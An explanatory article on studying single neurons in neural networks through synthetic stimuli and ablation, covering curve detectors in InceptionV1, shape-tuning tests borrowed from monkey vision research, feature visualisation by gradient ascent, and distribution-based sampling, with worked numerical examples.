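# Synthetic Stimuli and Neuron Ablation as Methods for Studying Single Neurons in Neural Networks

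## What drives a neuron and what a neuron drives

An artificial neural network computes an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word, from an input, such as an image or a piece of text. It does this in layers, each made of many small units called neurons, and each neuron outputs a number. Training sets the weights that connect the neurons. Nobody chooses what a particular neuron will respond to, so researchers have to find out afterwards by experiment.

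Researchers often study single neurons with two kinds of experiment. In one, they design an input for the experiment (a synthetic stimulus), feed it to the network and record how strongly the neuron responds. In the other, they keep the input the same, edit the network to remove the neuron's signal (an ablation) and record how the output changes. The first tests what drives the neuron and the second tests what the neuron drives, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

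### The calculation inside one neuron

A neuron multiplies each number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation:

a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

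For a neuron with inputs 3, 1 and 2, weights 2, −1 and 0.5, and a bias of −2, the sum is 6 − 1 + 1 − 2 = 4, so the activation is 4. An input with a negative weight inhibits the neuron, so if the second input rises from 1 to 7, the sum falls to −2 and the activation to 0.

The neuron also has outgoing weights, say 0.5 to a neuron P in the next layer and −1 to a neuron Q. At an activation of 4, it adds 2 to P's sum and subtracts 4 from Q's. If the other contributions to Q's sum, including its bias, add up to 1, the sum is −3 and Q outputs 0; without the neuron, Q would output 1. If they add up to −5, Q outputs 0 with or without the neuron. The effect of a neuron's firing therefore depends on the rest of the network and the current input as well as on its outgoing weights.

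A convolutional network, a standard design for images, applies the same weights at every position in the image. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons of this kind in InceptionV1, an image classifier. In one kind of layer, a 5×5 grid of weights links each neuron to each neuron in the previous layer, so the weighted sum covers a patch of 25 positions. Repeating this sum across the image produces a map of activations, called a channel. "Neuron" or "unit" usually means the whole channel, though *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on making images that activate neurons, uses "neuron" only for a channel at one position.

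Language models are mostly transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Attention blocks move information between tokens; feed-forward blocks process each token separately, and their hidden layer, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes, is typically four times as wide as the residual stream. The neurons in that hidden layer are the MLP neurons (for "multilayer perceptron"). Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, take the block apart neuron by neuron. With the incoming biases left out, neuron i computes

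aᵢ = ReLU(x · kᵢ)

and adds aᵢvᵢ to the residual stream. Here x is the vector that enters the block, the "key" kᵢ holds the neuron's incoming weights, and x · kᵢ is the same weighted sum as before. The "value" vᵢ holds its outgoing weights. The model they studied has 16 layers of 4,096 such neurons, and a typical stretch of text activates between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer.

Newer models, Llama and Gemma among them, use a gated version with two incoming weight vectors. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write its activation as

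a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

where Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU (Gemma uses a similar function, GeLU). This product can be strongly negative, and then the neuron subtracts its output vector from the residual stream where it would otherwise add it. Flipping the signs of both w_in and the output vector leaves the neuron's behaviour exactly as it was, so the sign of the activation is partly a convention. A researcher who lists only the most positive activations may miss half of what such a neuron responds to.

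### Two questions about one neuron

A neuron's incoming weights and everything upstream of them determine which properties of the input make it fire, while its outgoing weights and everything downstream determine what its firing changes. The architecture does not require any relationship between the two. For example, two neurons with identical incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights would fire on exactly the same sentences, but one would increase whatever the other decreased.

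Real networks contain neurons of both tendencies. Gerstner and Schütze compared incoming with outgoing weights in 12 language models, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. In the early-middle layers of every model, neurons that add more of the direction they detect dominate. Later layers tend towards neurons that remove it. So a neuron that fires when "review" is a likely next word may be making "review" likelier, or less likely, and its activations alone don't tell a researcher which. (The comparison uses weights only, so it describes what a neuron writes into the residual stream and leaves open what becomes of that further on.)

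Geva and colleagues studied the same gap using training text. For each neuron, they found the training passage that activated it most and checked whether the next word in the passage was the one the neuron's value vector promotes most. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. Some of the mismatch may come from the method, which converts value vectors into words as if every layer used the same coding as the final one.

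*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) examines both what activates a component of a model and what that component promotes in the output. One component activates mainly on sentences about business and financial competition and promotes the concept of war. The two descriptions make sense together, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", but either alone would mislead. The paper also compares input-based and output-based descriptions for 100 components of a Gemma model. The two were similar in 41% of cases and had no clear relation in 13%; in the rest, they complemented each other or the output-based description was more general. The sample included only input-based descriptions that had passed an input-based test and output-based descriptions that had passed an output-based test, so the 13% is hard to attribute to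 bad descriptions. The percentages don't carry over directly to neurons, because these components were directions found by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a layer's activations as combinations of a few active directions.

### Setting the input and setting the neuron

In both experiments, the researcher intervenes by setting a variable to a chosen value and letting everything downstream run as usual. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) formalizes this by treating a network as a set of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from the others. A "hard" intervention replaces the chosen variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Inputs are variables too, so feeding an image to a network is also an intervention.

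Write X for the input, A for the neuron's activation, Y for the output, and ← for "set to". The two experiments are then:

- **Stimulus:** set X ← s and read A.
- **Ablation:** set X ← x and A ← c, and read Y.

A single reading of either kind means little without a comparison. In a stimulus experiment, the researcher compares two inputs, s and s′, which differ in one property, and computes A(X ← s) − A(X ← s′). In an ablation, the researcher compares the unedited and ablated networks on the same input and computes Y(X ← x) − Y(X ← x, A ← c). The constant c may be zero, the neuron's average activation or its activation on another input, and the choice can alter the result. In the small network above, with Q as the output and c = 0, ablation changes Q from 0 to 1 in one case and leaves it at 0 in the other.

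The stimulus experiment does not measure the output Y, so a neuron whose outgoing weights were all zero could still pass every test of whether it responds to curves. Ablation overrides the input's effect on the activation A. It can show that the output on photographs of bicycles depends on the neuron, but not whether the wheels or the frame had been activating it.

Both methods come from neuroscience. Olah and colleagues list synthetic examples and tuning curves (plots of a neuron's response against one controlled property of the stimulus) among the classic methods of vision research. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, took their ablation approach from decades of experiments on the effects of brain damage. They point out that researchers can delete exactly one neuron in an artificial network, a precision neuroscientists cannot match. A follow-up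 to *Zoom In* from the same group, published later in 2020, studied curve-detecting neurons in detail and named synthetic stimuli and circuit editing (in that study, deliberately changing the network to ablate neurons) as techniques for studying neurons in general.

### Why the top dataset examples leave the cause open

An easier way to guess what a neuron responds to is to run a large dataset through the network and look at the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly. These inputs are called the neuron's dataset examples.

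One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to curves of a particular orientation, and many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show clocks. These photographs fit "clock detector" about as well as "curve detector". A photograph's pixels certainly cause the activation, but a clock's rim, hands and numerals appear together, so the photograph doesn't show which of them matters. Researchers who only choose among existing photographs can't remove the numerals and keep everything else fixed, but they can test a curve alone by drawing it.

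*Feature Visualization* gives more cases from the same network in which a neuron's top images don't show what it responds to. One neuron may respond to baseballs or to stripes, another to animal faces or to snouts, and a third to clouds or to fluffiness in general. The article's remedy is to build an image by optimisation, so that it contains what raises the activation and not merely what tends to accompany it. The article also notes that dataset examples are more varied and cover the whole range of activations, including weak ones, whereas optimisation usually yields one extreme image.

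Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found the same problem with text in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They searched several collections for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model. Among questions from the website Quora, these sentences asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with dates. In a collection of novels, they described characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had seen only one collection would have formed a simple but wrong account of the neuron.

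Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were a neuron's top examples or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for neurons and in only 4 of 29 random sets, so the patterns were real. But the average neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across four collections of sentences. The "neurons" here are coordinates of BERT's final hidden state, not MLP neurons. When the researchers replaced them with random directions in the same space, both annotators found patterns in 27 of 33 sets, so a clear pattern among top examples is poor evidence that a neuron is special. Part of the explanation is that each collection occupies its own region of BERT's internal space, and neighbouring sentences there resemble one another anyway.

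### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Sometimes the inputs that strongly activate a neuron are mixed because the neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated features. The standard example is unit 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues argue that the neuron is not responding to some subtle property these share, because images optimised for it contain distinctly recognisable cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

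How often neurons respond to unrelated patterns depends on what counts as unrelated. Geva and colleagues showed annotators the 25 text examples that most strongly activated each of 160 MLP neurons, and the annotators found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. Some of those patterns overlap. For example, one neuron responded to military contexts and also to text ending in "base" or "bases". A neuron may also look polysemantic only because the observer has no word for the one property it responds to.

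Superposition is a proposed explanation of polysemanticity, though writers often confuse the two. Researchers observe polysemanticity in individual neurons, while superposition is the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. On this hypothesis, each feature is a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations across many neurons, so some neurons must help represent several features. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles, and the small overlaps cause little interference as long as the features rarely occur together. Olah and colleagues found an apparent example in InceptionV1, where one layer contains a neuron that detects cars and the next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

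Polysemantic neurons don't necessarily imply superposition. For example, a layer might have two neurons and only two features, of strengths p and q, with the first neuron's activation equal to 2p + q and the second's equal to p + 2q. Both neurons are polysemantic because the features lie along directions other than the neurons' own, so each neuron responds to both features. Yet there is no superposition, since two features fit into two neurons with nothing lost. Twice the first activation minus the second, for instance, is 3p.

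Polysemanticity complicates both experiments. Testing unit 55 with drawn cat faces, however carefully varied, will never show that it also responds to cars. Ablating the unit removes both its cat signal and its car signal, so a resulting drop in the network's ability to recognise cars would not justify calling the neuron a car detector.

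## Stimuli drawn to a specification

To draw a stimulus, a researcher first needs a guess about what the neuron responds to. Suppose its top dataset examples suggest curves. A short program can draw a curve from a few numbers, such as orientation and radius, and the researcher can change one number at a time and record the neuron's activation. Images made this way are called rendered stimuli, and the researcher knows exactly how each one differs from the next.

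### From a guess to a tuning curve

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) applies this procedure to neurons that nobody had expected to find. Fifteen neurons in layer mixed3a of InceptionV1 appeared to respond where a finely patterned area meets a smooth or blurred one, such as a hummingbird's head feathers against an out-of-focus background. To test this, the researchers drew images with a high-frequency (fine) pattern on one side and a low-frequency (coarse) pattern on the other. They rotated the whole image in steps to see how the response depended on orientation, and varied the ratio between the two frequencies because they didn't know how different the frequencies had to be. They ran the resulting grid of images, with orientation along one axis and frequency ratio along the other, through the network and plotted each neuron's activation at every point.

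Each neuron responded strongly over only a limited range of orientations, and the fifteen together covered the full 360°. Varying the frequency ratio also checked this result. If a neuron's best orientation had shifted with the ratio, measuring it at any single ratio would have revealed little about the neuron.

*Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), a review of research on the eye, gives the standard reading of a tuning curve. A peak means the neuron is selective for the property, and a flat curve means its response is invariant to it. The same grid can show both. The fifteen detectors seem to draw on two groups of neurons in an earlier layer, one for fine patterns and one for coarse patterns. When the researchers tested each group on images of a single patterned region, its response depended on the pattern's frequency but hardly at all on its rotation. The pattern consisted of cosine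 waves at right angles and changed slightly as it turned, so even a perfectly invariant neuron could have produced a slightly wavy curve.

Studies of thousands of units can't rely on someone looking at each curve, so they need a number for selectivity. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, tested vision transformers, which are transformers that process images, with gratings: patches of parallel stripes that fade out towards the edges. They used 36 orientations, five stripe widths and four phases (positions of the stripes within the patch), which makes 720 images. For each unit and stripe width, they combined the responses across phases to get one response per orientation, then subtracted the lowest response from all the others. The selectivity index treats each remaining response r(θ) as an arrow pointing in the direction 2θ and divides the length of the arrows' sum by the sum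 of their lengths:

OSI = |Σ r(θ) · e^(2iθ)| / Σ r(θ)

The angle is 2θ because stripes turned by 180° have the same orientation. Responses of 4, 1, 0 and 1 at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° give an index of 4/6, or about 0.67, because the two 1s point in opposite directions and cancel. If all the response is at one orientation, the index is 1.

The index subtracts the lowest response, which discards the baseline, so a unit whose activation barely changes can score as high as one that goes from inactive to fully active. Mohan and colleagues also kept the stripe width that gave each unit its highest index, so some units could score well by chance. To allow for this, they shuffled the orientation labels many times, took the highest index across the five widths each time, and counted a unit as selective only if fewer than 5% of the shuffles reached its real index. About 5% of units with no orientation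 tuning would still pass. By this test, selective units were concentrated in the earlier layers. The units in that comparison were sparse-autoencoder features or coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons.

### Ten curve neurons

The 2020 follow-up to *Zoom In* covered ten neurons in layer mixed3b (3b) of InceptionV1. The researchers expected the work to take a week, but it took months. They chose curves as a test case in a wider dispute about whether neurons respond to meaningful features. Curves are easy to draw and only slightly more complex than edges, and most people in the field already accepted that early neurons detect edges.

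The researchers thought that people who disagree about whether a neuron "detects curves" often have different claims in mind, and they separated four. The causality claim is that curves themselves make the neuron fire, rather than something that accompanies them in photographs. The generality claim is that the neuron responds to a wide variety of curves, across many radii and regardless of colour, brightness and texture. The purity claim is that the neuron has no meaningful second function. The family claim is that the neurons as a group cover every orientation.

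The drawing program took an orientation and a curvature, and the researchers plotted each neuron's activation as a heatmap over the two. The strongest responses were up to 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average on the dataset, and came from curves similar in orientation and curvature to those in images optimised for the same neuron. A plain arc on an empty background includes no other object, such as a clock, that could cause the response, so this is good evidence that the curve itself causes it. The researchers based their causal claim on optimised images and on attribution, which traces an activation back to the parts of the input responsible for it. The drawn curves seem to be at least as direct as evidence.

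The region of strong response on the heatmap is roughly a triangle, narrow where the curves are almost straight and wide where they are tight. The region widens because a tight arc turns through many orientations, and a full circle through all of them, so a tight arc can be rotated a long way and still include the orientation that the neuron responds to. The neurons responded across a wide range of radii, and filling or colouring the shapes made little difference. These results support the claim that the neurons' responses generalize, at least across the kinds of variation that the researchers drew.

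The same heatmaps also show that "responds to curves at this orientation" accurately describes the broad pattern but can fail for a particular drawing. The triangles are wispy, and in places a barely perceptible change in orientation or curvature moves the activation by several standard deviations. A tuning curve sampled every ten degrees could miss these jumps completely. The researchers called the neurons fragile and found the same problem as early as the network's second layer, in neurons that detect edges. They also noted that the jumps appeared when only two properties varied, so the full space of possible pixel changes probably contains worse ones.

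The heatmaps also showed that the neurons responded partially to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations. This may be because an edge can count as a curve of infinite radius, or because the neurons respond to any shape with a suitably oriented piece of outline. To test this, the researchers drew angles. On the heatmap, the responses formed two thin lines, one for each side of the angle, at the positions where that side matched the direction of the neuron's preferred curve. The response was strongest where these lines met, because there the angle most resembled the curve.

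They then drew a series of shapes that rounded the angle into a curve step by step. Each rounder shape produced a higher peak than the one before, and the space between the two thin lines gradually filled in to form the triangle. If the neurons responded only to the orientation of a piece of outline, rounding the corner shouldn't have raised the peak this much. So curvature matters, but the response is graded, with edges and angles producing a weaker one.

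For the family claim, the researchers needed to see all ten neurons at once, so they plotted orientation as a direction around a circle and activation as distance from the centre. Each neuron appears as a petal on this radial tuning curve. The petals in 3b were clean and pointed in different directions, while curve neurons in the two preceding layers also had what the researchers called echoes, weaker responses to curves turned by 180°. The ten petals in 3b left two large gaps near the top of the circle and smaller ones near the bottom. The researchers attributed the gaps partly to "double curve" detectors in the same layer, which respond to curves in two orientations and help to fill them. Rotated photographs had given a similar result, with one neuron's response rising as another's fell.

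Drawing more curves can't establish that a neuron is pure, meaning that it responds only to curves, because such drawings don't test its response to anything else. The researchers relied instead on optimised images, which came out as curves even when the optimisation rewarded variety, and on sorting photographs by hand.

### Checking the drawings against photographs

A drawing that excites a neuron by 24 standard deviations is also very unlike the network's usual inputs. Neuron 3b:379, which the researchers studied most closely, is active in only 11% of cases in the dataset, and stronger activations are exponentially rarer. Its behaviour on ideal curves could in principle be a poor guide to how it responds to other inputs.

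One of the researchers therefore labelled more than 800 dataset images by hand, without seeing the activations. He took a fixed number of images from each band of activation so that strong responses were well represented. He sorted the images into four groups: curves oriented like the one in the neuron's optimised image, imperfect curves (too flat, slightly off in orientation or interrupted by an angle), no curve, and curves more than 45° away from the neuron's orientation. The groups separated cleanly by activation. Strongly activating images contained good curves, weakly activating ones contained imperfect curves, and the most strongly inhibiting ones contained curves facing the wrong way.

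However, when the researchers weighted the activation bands by how often they occur in the dataset, the evidence that the neuron detects curves looked much weaker. Strong activations are so rare that they disappeared from the plot, and most of the images labelled as curves seemed to fall where the neuron was inactive or nearly so. The researchers partly attributed this to labelling errors, since even a small error rate among a huge number of weak activations can produce more mislabelled images than there are strong activations. They also questioned whether frequency was the right measure, because a neuron that outputs 0 passes nothing on to later layers.

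They instead multiplied each activation by its probability, which gives its contribution to the neuron's expected (average) activation. For example, suppose 900 of 1,000 image patches leave a neuron at 0, 90 produce an activation of 10, and the other 10 produce an activation of 200. The ten strong responses come from 1% of the patches but make up 2,000 of the 2,900 total activation, or 69%. Measured this way, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the expected activation of 3b:379.

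The 55% figure leaves a lot unexplained, which the researchers attributed to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. They used attribution to re-examine images that activated the neuron but that the labeller hadn't classed as curves, and found subtle curves in many. The labeller had also reported afterimages from looking at so many curves, which made faint ones hard to judge. This explanation is plausible, but the second look, unlike the first, wasn't blind, because the researchers knew that the neuron had fired and were looking for a reason. The photographs show that curves are the largest part of what drives this neuron in practice, but they don't rule out a weak second function. The detailed labelling also covers only one of the ten neurons.

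### Filling the gaps in the family

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and tested the resulting features on the same kind of drawn curves. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others filled several gaps in the radial tuning curve, which shows that the network has curve features at some orientations for which it has no individual neuron.

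Gorton also examined one of the double curve neurons. It decomposed mainly into three features. Two responded to a single curve each, and the third still responded to both. When Gorton trained further autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity, the double feature's maximum activation shrank and those of the single-curve features grew, which fits the idea that the neuron carries two separate curve signals in superposition. Gorton calls the paper "a very early report", and it offers examples without a systematic test, so it is better evidence that such features exist than of how common they are.

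Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that even Gorton's features divide up something continuous. A sparse autoencoder gives each feature a single direction, but they used a related method that gives each feature a group of directions. One group remained active for drawn curves of every orientation. As the curve rotates through a full turn, the group's output traces a closed loop. Components that repeat once, twice and three times per turn accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the loop's variance. The component that repeats twice is the same for a curve and for that curve turned by 180°, and they think it is what some curve neurons whose responses repeat every 180° are responding to.

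If this is right, the ten neurons sample one continuous representation of orientation, and a gap is only an orientation at which no neuron happens to peak. The family claim would then be more secure for the layer than for the ten neurons. This reasoning is somewhat circular because the method assumes that features can take this form, although Fel and colleagues report that the pattern is far from random.

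Other researchers have reused the curve drawings. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports radial tuning curves for sparse-autoencoder features in the second layer of a vision transformer. Each feature responded at a specific angle, and together they covered all angles, much like the neurons in InceptionV1. *Curve Circuits* (2021) used drawn curves to compare handwritten curve neurons with learned ones.

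### Shapes from monkey experiments

The curve researchers designed their stimuli for neurons they had already identified. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) instead applied a fixed set of stimuli from neuroscience to a whole network, the image classifier AlexNet. Earlier experiments had used the set to study neurons in V4, a middle stage of the macaque visual system. It contains 362 images, made from 51 simple closed shapes at up to eight rotations each. Pospisil and colleagues drew the shapes in white on black and recorded the responses of 22,096 units, taking only the unit at the centre of the image from each convolutional channel.

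Many V4 neurons respond to a particular kind of bend in a particular part of a shape's outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left. The standard model describes each piece of the outline by two numbers. One is its curvature c, from −1 for a sharp dent to +1 for a sharp point, and the other is its angular position a, as seen from the centre of the shape. The predicted response is

R = k · max [ exp(−(c − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) · exp(−(a − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²) ]

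where the maximum is over all pieces of the outline and k is a scaling constant. This is the product of two bell-shaped tuning curves. They peak at the unit's preferred curvature μ_c and preferred position μ_a, and the σ values set their widths. Because of the maximum, only the best-matching piece of the outline counts. For a unit with a preferred position of 135° and a width of 23°, moving the ideal point to 112° multiplies the predicted response by e^(−1/2), or about 0.61.

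Pospisil and colleagues tried 16 values for each of the four tuning parameters, or 65,536 combinations, and kept the one whose predictions correlated best with the unit's responses. With so many candidates, some fit is likely by chance, so they ran two controls. In the first, they shuffled each unit's responses across the shapes, and 99% of units had correlations below 0.07, whereas 99% were above 0.07 with the real responses. The second used a copy of the network with random weights. About 14% of its units still had correlations above 0.5, though none reached the top of the range found in the trained network. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that a unit has learned anything about shape.

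One of the best-fitting units was Conv2-113, in the second convolutional layer. Its correlation with the model was 0.78, and the fit indicated a preference for sharp points at the upper left. All eight shapes that activated it most had such a point, and none of the eight that activated it least did. On this evidence, it looked as good as the best V4 neurons.

The unit did badly on the next test, in which Pospisil and colleagues shifted the whole set of shapes sideways and checked whether it still responded to the same ones. With the shapes 13 pixels to the left, its overall response was still 87% of its maximum, but the correlation with its original responses was close to zero, so it was responding strongly to different shapes. A unit that detected points at the upper left of an object should have kept the same preferences. Such consistency was rare in early layers, and only the last four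 layers had typical values close to or above those of V4 neurons.

The photographs suggested that Conv2-113 was responding to lines at one particular orientation, which appeared in the patches that activated it most out of 50,000 natural images. Shapes with a sharp point at the upper left also contain these lines, because they have long edges running up to the point. The model had predicted the responses to the 362 shapes well, but its explanation for them was wrong.

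In the middle layers, the photographs agreed with the shapes more often. One unit in the third convolutional layer responded most to the rounded lower borders of light objects, particularly dogs' paws. In the last layers, the shapes only partly explained the units' responses. Pospisil and colleagues compared the best photograph with the best shape for the ten units in each layer that behaved most like V4 neurons. The response to the photograph was about twice as large in the second to fourth layers, four to five times as large in the sixth and seventh, and more than eight times as large in the eighth and final layer. The final-layer unit for "red wolf" responded selectively to drawn shapes, in a way that fitted a pair of pointed ears, but a strong response required much more than an outline.

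### Alternatives nobody drew

However carefully responses are measured, a stimulus set can refute an alternative explanation only if that explanation predicts a different response to at least one image in the set. For conv2-113, "points at the upper left" and "lines at this orientation" predicted similar responses to centred closed shapes, so the 362 images did little to distinguish them. Bare lines and striped textures would have worked much better, but the set contained none. The curve researchers could reject "any outline with the right orientation" because they had thought of that alternative and drawn angles to test it.

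The choice of what to hold fixed matters in the same way. Pospisil and colleagues drew only white shapes on black, and they assume that black shapes on white would have revealed more units that respond to dark objects. 13% of units did not respond to any of the shapes, so the study can't show what those units do respond to.

In the curve study, too, images optimised for the curve neurons contain small lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, and the neurons appear to have a weak preference for them. A program that draws smooth arcs from an orientation and a curvature will never produce these lines, however finely it varies the two numbers. When tested on drawn curves, neuron 4a:406 in the next layer appeared to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles. Its dataset examples showed the tops of cups and pans viewed at a slant. The researchers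 decided it was better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, which would explain the extra angles.

Adding parameters helps, but the number of images grows quickly. With 20 values per parameter, a grid of two parameters has 400 images and a grid of six has 64 million. An input to AlexNet has 227 × 227 pixels in three colours, or about 155,000 numbers, so even the larger grid covers very few of the possible inputs. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, describe classic tuning curves as slices through a landscape with many more dimensions. Around the peaks they mapped for neurons in the visual cortex, the response fell smoothly. The wisps in the curve heatmaps suggest that InceptionV1's landscape is rougher, so a researcher can't safely assume that the response between two sampled points lies between their measured values. A slice also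 gives no information about peaks elsewhere in the landscape.

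## Stimuli found by optimisation

Optimisation lets a researcher find stimuli for a neuron without first guessing what it responds to, as she must when drawing them by hand. She picks a neuron, and an algorithm changes an image little by little to raise the neuron's activation. This method, called activation maximisation or feature visualisation, dates from 2009, and its images have shaped much of what researchers believe about single neurons in image networks.

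### Climbing the gradient

Write a(x) for the neuron's activation on an image x. The optimised stimulus is

x* = argmax [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

where argmax means the image that makes the bracket as large as possible. R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural in some chosen respect, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

Nobody can try every image, so researchers use gradient ascent. They start from random noise, run it through the network and read the neuron's activation. Then they compute the gradient, which lists how much the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and only the image changes. The researchers add a small multiple η of the gradient to the image,

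x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

and repeat (with a penalty, they use the gradient of the whole bracket). Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, used 1,000 steps for each image.

The earlier example neuron, with weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and a bias of −2, has an activation of 4 on the inputs 3, 1 and 2. While it is active, its gradient equals its weights. With η = 0.1, one step moves the inputs to 3.2, 0.9 and 2.05 and raises the activation to 4.525. More steps would keep raising it indefinitely, so the search needs limits, such as the range of values a pixel can take. If the activation starts at 0, the gradient is also 0 and doesn't show how to change the inputs. The researcher can instead maximise the weighted sum before the ReLU.

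For a neuron deeper in the network, the gradient changes with the image, because each step can switch earlier neurons on or off. The search therefore climbs to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest, and a different starting image may lead to a different peak.

Researchers also have to choose what to maximise. In a convolutional network, they can maximise a neuron's activation at one position or across the whole channel. For an output class, they can maximise the class's raw score or its probability. The probability of "bee" rises when the score for "bee" goes up or when the scores for other classes go down. An image that maximises it may therefore contain little that is specific to bees. *Feature Visualization* reports that maximising raw scores produces better-looking images.

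### Why the raw result looks like noise

Without a penalty or other constraint, gradient ascent usually produces an image full of fine speckle that strongly activates the neuron but contains almost nothing recognisable. *Feature Visualization* relates this speckle to adversarial examples, images with small, deliberately chosen changes that make a network misclassify them. The cause of the speckle is only partly understood. Many networks contain layers that skip positions or merge neighbouring ones. Each such layer leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient as it is propagated back to the pixels, and the search adds these patterns to the image at every step.

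The oldest remedies penalise fine detail. A common penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Both methods also suppress real edges, which many neurons respond to.

Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each optimisation step. Speckle that activates the neuron only at exact pixel positions stops doing so when the image moves, but an eye or a curve still activates it. Even small changes are very effective.

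Researchers can also represent the image as a sum of waves and optimise the wave coefficients instead of the pixels. Zhu and Cangelosi start from random coefficients, convert them into an image, transform it at random, and backpropagate the gradient to the coefficients. With suitable scaling, coarse patterns can grow as easily as fine ones. *Feature Visualization* points out that this does not move the peaks and only changes which ones the search tends to reach.

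Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. A 2023 method called MACO (Magnitude Constrained Optimization) fixes the magnitudes at those of natural images and optimises only the phases, so the search can't add more fine detail than natural images contain.

The strongest constraint comes from a generator, a network trained to turn a list of numbers into a realistic image. The search changes these numbers, so every candidate looks more or less like a photograph. This makes it hard to tell which parts of the image reflect the neuron and which the generator. A generator that learned round rims mostly from clocks might add numerals to an image meant for a curve neuron. This would bring back the confusion between curves and clocks that optimisation was supposed to remove.

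Weakly constrained optimisation produces images that contain little besides what activates the neuron, but they are unlike anything the network normally processes. Stronger constraints make the images more realistic but can also introduce features that only correlate with what activates the neuron. Searching a dataset is the extreme case of a strong constraint, because it allows only images already in the dataset.

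### Sampling instead of maximising

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that much of the trouble comes from looking for a maximum at all. Maximising a(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)). In many dimensions, the most probable point can be very unlike a typical one. For example, a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions is densest at its centre, yet nearly all points drawn from it lie about 32 standard deviations away.

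They propose drawing typical images from a distribution that favours strong activation:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β a(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of x among natural images and β sets how strongly activation counts. Suppose 90% of images give an activation of 0, 9% give 1 and 1% give 3. With β = 1, these shares become about 67%, 18% and 15%, and with β = 2 they become 16%, 12% and 72%. Of all distributions with the same average activation, the reweighted distribution is the closest to that of natural images in KL divergence.

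Their method, EnergyDPS, samples approximately from this distribution using a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, the model predicts the finished image. EnergyDPS computes the gradient of the activation on that prediction and moves the image slightly in the gradient's direction.

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 features of the vision model DINOv3, tuning activations to comparable levels across methods. Four people saw sets of four images without knowing which method had made them, and rated from 1 to 4 how clearly the images in each set shared a concept. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, which steers an image generator through its text prompt. Two AI raters also rated EnergyDPS highest.

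This was a small pilot, and a clear image may still misrepresent the feature. The raters did not predict activations or score dataset examples for comparison. The pilot also tested features from a transcoder, a variant of a sparse autoencoder, rather than neurons. Zhou and colleagues warn that a preference for natural-looking images may hide unnatural patterns that are important to how the model works. EnergyDPS handles the speckle well, but the doubt about strong constraints still applies to it.

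### Searching over text

Gradient ascent doesn't carry over directly to language models, because text can't be changed in small steps the way a pixel can be made 1% brighter. The network converts each token into a vector, and the neuron's activation has a gradient with respect to that vector, but following the gradient leads to vectors that don't correspond to any token. Trying every text is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens.

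A workable search uses the gradient as a rough guide to which tokens to swap. If g is the gradient of the activation at one position, replacing a token whose vector is e with one whose vector is e′ changes the activation by roughly (e′ − e) · g. For a ten-token text, the researcher can estimate the effect of all of the roughly 500,000 single swaps, run the most promising few hundred through the network, keep the best one and repeat the process. She has to run them because the estimate is reliable only for small changes, and a swap is a large one.

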